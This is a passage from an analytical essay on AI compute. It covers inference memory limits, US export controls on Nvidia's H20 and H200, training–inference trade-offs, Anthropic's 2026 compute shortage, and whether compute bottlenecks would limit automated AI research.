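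Short chats are limited by memory bandwidth when there are few users and by memory capacity when there are more. With enough chips to hold several hundred conversations at once, the system comes close to being limited by arithmetic speed instead.

Long documents take up much more memory. A document of 50,000 tokens needs a 16-gigabyte cache, so four H100s can hold only ten such documents. When generating answers (decode), the chips produce 440 tokens a second in total and use about 3 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Before that, they have to process each document (prefill), which takes 2.6 seconds at peak arithmetic speed. If the answer is shorter than about 1,150 tokens, prefill takes more of the chips' time than decode. Arithmetic is therefore the main limit on summarising long documents, while memory is the main limit on discussing them at length.

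Agents probably run into memory capacity first. A coding agent calls the model repeatedly with a growing history, most of which is the same each time. If the developer keeps the cache, it occupies memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish. If the developer deletes it, the chips must repeat the prefill, which takes 2.6 seconds for 50,000 tokens. The developer can also move the cache to ordinary memory and reload it when the agent continues, which should take well under a second. Within limits, then, a developer can use more computation or cheaper memory in place of scarce memory.

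Ma and Patterson similarly name bandwidth and communication delay between chips as the main limits on ordinary decode. For mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models and long contexts, they add memory capacity. The only recent trend they list that mainly requires more arithmetic is diffusion, in which a model produces all its output at once and then refines it.

They also propose using high-bandwidth flash to relax the limit on capacity. A stack of it would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of HBM, and read data at the same rate. But flash wears out if a chip writes to it too often, so it could hold weights, which don't change while a model runs, but not a KV cache, which grows with every token. A model with short conversations would benefit most, since its weights take up most of the memory.

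### Training ceilings that do not carry over

A trained model does not need new training data to run. A developer can serve twice as many users with the same weights, so the amount of data available for training does not limit the number of tokens served.

Inference also does not need a single large site. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes 8,000 racks of chips for training a model with a trillion parameters. To run eight copies of it, each serving 64 users at a time, "a handful of racks would do". The copies don't need to exchange anything, and their answers are small enough to send easily over long distances. At full output, the four H100s in the earlier example would produce only about 100 kilobytes of text a second.

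A developer that cannot get 10 gigawatts on one campus could therefore run its models at a hundred sites with 100 megawatts each. Total power, chip supply and memory still limit inference, which is why the memory shortage of 2026 affects it directly. But the size of the largest grid connection is a poor predictor of how many tokens developers can serve.

The latency wall applies only partly to running a trained model. Adding chips can raise total output without hitting the wall because different users' answers do not depend on one another, unlike the batches in a training run, which must be processed in sequence. The tokens within each answer must still be generated in sequence. At 48 tokens a second, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens takes about three and a half minutes, and extra chips shorten this time only until the delays between chips dominate.

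Inference is usually harder to delay than training. A developer with too few chips can let a training run take a few months longer, but most users will not wait until night, when machines are free. Some inference jobs, such as processing a large archive, can wait until then.

### American export rules and the H20

American chip export controls show what can happen when policymakers treat one limit as a measure of all AI work. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened its rules a year later. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each number. Regulators also consider TPP divided by the chip's area, but neither measure includes memory.

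Within weeks, Nvidia had samples of the H20, a chip for China. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that its arithmetic speed was just low enough to comply, yet it ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* lists its speed as 148 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 15 percent of the H100's. But it has 96 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, both about 20 percent more than the H100. The H20 needs only 37 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for the H100, so it is much better suited to decode.

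The roofline model shows where this helps. The table applies it to Llama 3 70B, assuming that both chips reach their peak speed and bandwidth and that there are no delays between chips.

| Work | H100 | H20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One short chat, two chips | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Many chats of 1,000 tokens, four chips | 23,000 tokens/s | 4,200 tokens/s |
| Many documents of 50,000 tokens, four chips | 440 tokens/s | 610 tokens/s |
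| Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens, two chips | 0.07 s | 0.47 s |

The H20 generates tokens about a fifth faster for a single user, and its advantage is larger with long documents. It is much slower when many users have short chats, because it reaches the limit of its computing power at about 40 users, and it is also much slower at prefill. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* claims an advantage only for particular workloads, with 25 percent less delay between tokens in small batches. Saying that the H20 is 20 percent faster "at inference" is too general.

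The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, made that more general claim in April 2025. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued that the government should block a pending order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It also noted an inconsistency in the rules, which since December 2024 had covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately but not the same memory inside a chip package. IFP proposed either closing this gap or adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds.

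The original rule had a reasonable purpose and partly worked. When the government wrote it, frontier progress depended mainly on training, and inference was a small part of development. The H20 is poor for training because nearly seven are needed to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. IFP itself considers the rationale for the controls sound and quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The table also shows that a limit on arithmetic restricts a good deal of inference.

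The critics' stronger point is that inference has become more important. Developers now use it to improve answers by letting models reason for longer, to generate training data, and in reinforcement learning. A threshold that ignores memory therefore restricts a smaller part of AI development than it did in 2023, even though the chips and the rule are the same.

Shortly after IFP published its report, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports required a licence, which stopped the sales. It later approved limited quantities, but Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*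 puts the H200's processing power at more than six times that of the H20.

IFP estimated that, per dollar, Nvidia's H200 provides about the same memory bandwidth as the newer B300 but only 70 percent as much arithmetic. A Chinese developer with H200s would therefore pay about 50 percent more than an American one for the same training capacity, but nearly the same amount for many kinds of inference. A ban on the latest chips thus holds back training more than inference.

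The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory bandwidth to its criteria in January 2026, but the rule made exports easier. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Exporters had to meet conditions such as independent testing and a cap on exports at half the volume sold to American customers.

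The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. Yet around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing's import policy was the binding constraint on those chips, so a more generous American licence would not have let them in. Memory also limits China's alternatives, and Epoch AI regards the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the binding constraint on Huawei's chip production in the near term.

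On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The H20 and H200 remained eligible for licences, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, while newer generations were barred.

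In the same week, BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres. A licence is required when a data centre provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the proper restrictions were in place and remote access "has been curtailed".

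The new threshold of 12 million TPP again measures only arithmetic. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates it to about 750 H100s or the same number of H200s, although the H200 is better at inference. About 5,070 H20s would also reach the threshold, and together they have eight times the memory bandwidth of 750 H100s.

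## How training and inference compete for compute and replace each other

Training and inference run largely on the same chips, so a developer with too few must decide which to cut back. Each can also partly replace the other. A model with less training can often match a better-trained one by using more compute for each answer, and more training can reduce the compute each answer needs.

### Exchange rates

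Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Inference compute per token therefore depends on the size of the model but not on the amount of training data. A developer can train a smaller model on more data than under the Chinchilla rule, which increases training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by having the model attempt each problem several times.

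*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far training and inference compute can be traded for each other without changing performance. The table gives the largest trade it reports for each method, with powers of ten converted to multiples.

| Method | Training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller model, more data | × 16 | ÷ 5 |
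| Pruning | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Searching further ahead in a board game | ÷ 40 | × 40 |
| Several attempts, costly to check | ÷ 10 | × 28 |
| Very many attempts, cheap to check | ÷ 1,000 | × 1,000,000 |

Pruning removes the weights that matter least and retrains the rest. If each round removes 20 percent of the remaining weights, shrinking a model to a tenth of its size takes about ten rounds and 4.5 times the original training compute.

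Repeated attempts work well when a computer can check the answers, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. Suppose a well-trained model solves a problem once in 10 attempts and a weaker one once in 100. The better model needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, and the weaker one needs about 230. But if a person has to check the answers, the developer can submit only a few, and the extra attempts are wasted if the filter that chooses which answers to submit picks the wrong ones.

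The last row of the table is the least reliable. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated far beyond their data on coding problems, and on an easier set of mathematics problems, further attempts eventually stopped helping. As a rule of thumb, they expect each method to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining two methods might allow a cut of 100 to 1,000 times. Tasks that depend on specific facts allow smaller trades, since a model cannot work out a fact it never learned.

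Newer data fit the rule of thumb. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models need to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. (MIRI calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 14-fold is closer to 1.2.)

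Whether a trade between training and inference reduces total compute depends on how much people use the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ per token to run. Training with a tenth of that compute would have saved 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If each token then took ten times as much compute, the extra inference would use up the saving after 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company generated about that many in a day. A research team that needed only 100 million tokens would keep 99.9 percent of the saving.

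Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected developers to sell models that are cheap to run and to keep more capable but more expensive versions for themselves or a few customers.

### The cheapest split

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil used these exchange rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead train with 10 units and use a tenth of the compute for each answer. Training and inference would then take 10 units each, reducing the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality.

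More generally, suppose that raising training compute by β powers of ten lowers inference compute by α powers of ten. A small step in that direction adds an amount proportional to βT to the training bill, T, and saves an amount proportional to αI on the inference bill, I. At the cheapest split the two are equal, so βT = αI, and

training's share of compute = α/(α + β)

For smaller models trained on more data, α is 0.7 and β is 1.2, so training should take 37 percent of the compute. For several attempts that are hard to check, it should take 59 percent. The exchange rates behind these figures are averages over the whole trade, and the rate at any point may differ. But training or inference should take more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate is very lopsided, and none of the rates in the table is that lopsided.

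The argument fails once a developer has used up the known ways to save on inference, because the developer then has nothing left to trade. The argument also assumes the developer knows in advance how much customers will use the model.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is a weak test of the prediction. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on research and development, of which $3 billion was for training and $2 billion for research. The $2 billion is a guess. Epoch AI doubled a reported $1 billion, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", because it took that to mean two years. Part of the data was a projection for the last quarter of the year, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

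Final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion. Inference cost nearly four times as much as the final runs, but little more than a third as much as all research and development. The right comparison depends on whether a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments beforehand. In both comparisons, the two amounts are within a factor of ten of each other, so the accounts are consistent with Erdil's prediction, but a very wide range of other budgets would be too.

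### What o1 changed

Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At the time, users could turn it on or off but had little control over its length. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. The answers of such models keep improving as they reason for longer. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

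OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One plotted scores against the compute used for RL training, and the other against the compute used per answer (inference). Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the slopes. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

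One reason may be that a model learns little from each answer in RL. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as learning to predict text.

RL also makes longer reasoning useful. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated this benefit from RL's direct effect on the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He estimated how well it would score if it wrote no more than the earlier model he assumes it was built from, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

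| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Longer answers account for most of the gain on all three tests, and on the MATH problems they used up to 30 times as many tokens. This evidence comes from one model family, and the shares of the gain depend on the shape of the curve Ord fitted.

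Ord concludes that further progress will be expensive in a new way. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Increasing RL was cheap only while RL cost much less than pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A tenfold increase in RL from 1 to 10 percent of the cost of pre-training raises the total training cost by about 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

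Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates how expensive the longest tasks had become, using a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long they would take a person. For each hour a person would need, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as a software engineer. Its o3 model cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR was still estimating them.

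Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, however, that such costs soon fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on tests than in real work.

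Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. Better RL methods have also probably made the curve steeper since then.

The reply is convincing for any fixed level of ability. If a task costs 100 times too much when a model first manages it, and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the task becomes affordable in two to three years. But this does not show that the most advanced work will get cheaper, because by then the frontier will have moved to longer tasks that need more reasoning. Ord's argument mainly gives reason to expect a delay between when a model can first do a task and when people can afford to use it for that task.

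### Capability after a ceiling on training

If training compute stopped growing, extra inference could still make the best model perform like one trained with 10 times as much compute, or perhaps 100 times as much on tasks that divide into steps. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a tenfold gain is worth about 20 months of growth, and a hundredfold gain a little over three years. A ceiling on training compute would therefore not immediately stop capability from improving, but inference can replace only a limited amount of training, and every answer would need the extra inference again.

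It would also be slow, because a million tokens of reasoning take almost six hours at the 48 tokens a second calculated earlier for a single user. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but one long chain of reasoning can't be split up to run in parallel.

Whether developers can use more inference once training stops growing depends on why it stopped. If they ran out of data or reached the latency wall, they could use the spare chips for inference. If they could not get enough power at one site, they could run the model at many smaller ones. But if the world ran short of chips or total power, inference would be limited too, and developers could expand it only by taking compute from training or from other customers. A forecaster who treats every limit on training as a limit on capability will be too pessimistic in the first two cases and may be roughly right in the third.

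### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI usually increased training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and still produced a better model.

Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training spending unchanged.

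These figures are only meant to give a sense of scale. Epoch AI's separate cost estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The total cost is about $130 million using the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion using the high end.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models need more experiments, and each experiment costs more. Good problems for RL also take time to collect, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from outside the company, but they fit OpenAI's spending. Its compute budget for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it had more compute overall even though the final training run became smaller.

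Measuring progress by the size of OpenAI's latest training run would have shown a decline in 2025. The compute available for a single run was probably not the binding constraint. More time, or more compute for experiments, would have helped more.

Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, after which every further increase would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

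### Reinforcement learning gives training the limits of inference

In RL, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Writing the answers is inference, and memory bandwidth often limits it, as it does when the model serves customers, because the model generates one token at a time. Adjusting the weights works like the rest of training, because the chips can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

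Denain and Wu account for this when they estimate the cost of training runs. They assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in RL. (Their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for RL.)

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so if the developer trains on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the chips run at 5 percent of their peak speed during generation and 25 percent during training, generation takes five hours for every three hours of training, or about 63 percent of the total time.

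If generation is limited only by memory bandwidth and the rest of the run only by arithmetic speed, doubling memory bandwidth would make the whole run 45 percent faster, while doubling arithmetic speed would make it 23 percent faster. In ordinary pre-training, doubling arithmetic speed would usually help far more than doubling memory bandwidth.

RL also loosens one of the limits on training by letting a developer spread part of the run over several sites. Separate groups of chips can generate answers without exchanging data until the next update. But an agent that is learning to do long tasks has to finish each attempt before anyone can score it. If an attempt takes six hours, more chips allow more attempts at once but do not make any of them shorter.

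A model's training compute is harder to measure when a larger model writes its training examples. Writing them is inference for the large model, but it produces training data for the small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the large one. The answer can change how models rank by training compute, even if every developer reports its figures honestly.

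### Anthropic's shortage in early 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI cites a report that the company expected slower growth in 2026. Even at that tenfold rate, annualised revenue would have reached only about $23 billion by the end of May. Parekh's *AI* quotes The New York Times as reporting that chief executive Dario Amodei now thought the company could grow 80-fold in the year.

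Amodei had chosen to be cautious about buying compute. In February, he said Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had weakened demand for its shares.

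Dylan Patel, the analyst who described the memory shortage, estimated that Anthropic would need about $40 billion of compute to support $60 billion of additional revenue, or 4 GW at his figure of $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's later accounts suggest this outside estimate was too high. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. Assuming revenue grew steadily, it was roughly $10 billion in the first five months alone. Anthropic therefore spent at most 25 cents on compute for paying customers per dollar of revenue, compared with 67 cents in Patel's estimate. At the lower ratio, another $60 billion of revenue would require about $15 billion of compute, or 1.5 GW.

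Even 1.5 GW is hard to obtain within a few months. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, and lenders have provided nearly that much. The money pays for five data centres with a total capacity of 1.43 GW and for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was limited by how much capacity it had ordered a year or more earlier.

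A company in this position can limit customers' usage, rent machines from others or take chips from research. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers complained of usage limits and blocked tools, which they took as evidence of a shortage. Anthropic rented capacity, including some from SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres. By the third quarter, its spending on compute and infrastructure had risen to nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

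Anthropic does not seem to have moved many chips from research to serving customers. Paying customers apparently got a smaller share of its compute than a year earlier, even though they wanted more than it could supply. Anthropic apparently expected to gain more from its next model, or from using its models internally, than from additional sales. The shortage of compute for customers therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic chose to divide its compute.

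AI labs can rent compute only while someone else has spare machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which left a large amount they could potentially rent. But demand appears to be growing faster than the amount available.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's latest chips could generate if all of them ran a large open model. These chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of agents with a long history. Epoch AI estimates that demand is 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing 3.4-fold.

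At the top of that range, demand is a fifth of the capacity for short prompts and would reach it in about 18 months. The estimate assumes none of the chips are used for training. If half were, demand would reach capacity in about 10 months. For long prompts, demand may already exceed capacity.

The supply of compute for agents may be growing faster than this. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. New chips have therefore improved more for serving agents than for work limited by arithmetic, such as pre-training. Even 4.6-fold growth would fall well short of a tenfold rise in demand.

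### How many copies a training cluster can run

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, argue that doubling compute therefore more than doubles output. Doubling inference compute allows twice as many answers. Doubling training compute as well can cut the compute needed for each answer by a factor of about 1.5, if the developer trains a smaller model on more data. Together they triple the number of answers of the same quality, at least until more training no longer reduces the compute needed for each answer.

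Some forecasts go further and assume that a cluster large enough to train a model can immediately run a huge workforce of copies. This is easy to check. Training takes 6ND FLOP, and each token then takes 2N, so the arithmetic that trained the model could instead have produced

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, about the number Meta used for Llama 3, could use it to produce 45 trillion tokens in the same amount of time, whatever the model's size. If training took 90 days, that would be about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for 580,000 workers at 10 tokens a second each.

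This assumes that chips are as efficient at running the model as they were at training it. In the RL example, they ran at 5 percent of their peak speed when generating tokens and 25 percent when training. At one-fifth the efficiency, the cluster could support about 116,000 workers. Even that number may be too high for agents with long histories, since the four H100s in the earlier example used only about 3 percent of their arithmetic capacity on long documents.

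The number of tokens per task matters more. The original calculation assumes that a copy does a worker's job at 10 tokens a second. If long reasoning makes each task take 100 times as many tokens, the cluster can still run 580,000 copies at full efficiency, but they do the work of only 5,800 workers. At one-fifth of that efficiency, the cluster does the work of about 1,160.

A hundredfold increase in inference is not an extreme assumption, since o1 needed that much more to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. A common mistake is to measure a model's ability when it reasons for a long time, but count copies as if it answered immediately. Better training may later reduce the number of tokens needed, as it did on FrontierMath, so the estimated number of copies with a given ability should rise over time and is likely to be lowest just after a model first acquires that ability.

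A developer would also want to use much of the cluster for other things. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that the leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments, and 20 percent to generate training data. If copies got 10 percent of the cluster in the example, the 116,000 workers would fall to about 12,000. If they also needed 100 times as many tokens per task, they would be equivalent to about 120 workers.

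## Whether computing power or research effort limits AI research

A developer could one day run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that is the output of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. If expert-level work took 100 times as many tokens, the number would drop to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

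These AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If progress could keep accelerating without new hardware, the result might be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms and the better algorithms yield better AI researchers. If a fixed stock of chips prevented this, most of the extra researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

### The objection and Davidson's replies

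In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which algorithms work, and experiments take compute. More and better researchers can waste less compute, but only until every experiment is as useful as possible. After that, progress slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

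Economists can state the objection more precisely using the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and research labour. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. If that value applied to AI research and both inputs had equal weight, unlimited labour could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. The economic estimates that Davidson mentions range from about 0.45 to 0.87, implying a maximum speed-up of roughly 2-fold to 100-fold.

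Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, but a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent. Firms can also substitute one input for another more easily once they have had time to reorganise, and he expects this to take fast AI researchers days or weeks instead of years.

The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. At σ = 0.7, even unlimited labour could speed up progress only six times. Either the respondents overestimated the value of talent or σ is higher in AI research, and the survey is too small to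 show which.

The most important premise is that the supply of experiments is fixed. Davidson replies that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these large experiments, because they make the experiments and the largest runs more productive by the same factor.

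Davidson thinks this answer wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it would be stronger if it covered individual developers, because the leading ones may have gained a larger share of the world's compute. If so, they may be able to run as many large experiments as before.

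Davidson also estimates σ by working backwards from the maximum speed-up in AI progress. He finds it implausible that the maximum is below tenfold with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and somewhat implausible that it is below thirtyfold, because they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every step of training. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, but admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

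Within Davidson's range, the exact value of σ makes little difference at first but matters more as research labour grows. If compute is fixed, a tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software alone could achieve as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

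### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. They count 27 observations, each of one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, so when the price of compute relative to wages halves, compute per employee rises sixfold and spending on compute relative to spending on labour triples. This suggests that labour can replace compute in AI research.

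The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu define this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

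In both versions, spending shifted from wages to compute, but the price of the input moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute got cheaper, so its rising share of spending suggests that compute substitutes for researchers. A near-frontier experiment got more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the same shift in spending suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The answer depends on whether researchers need units of compute or near-frontier experiments.

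Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as similar in all cases, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1 and would make compute and labour complements. With equal weights, the maximum speed-up would still be more than 300-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements.

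The second column is steadier, but it depends on a weakly supported assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data. They admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

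This assumption also undermines the main statistical argument against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if that version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change σ, yet it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. But research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so the control removes all variation in research compute. The new estimate reflects only how the number of employees changed with prices and the size of training runs.

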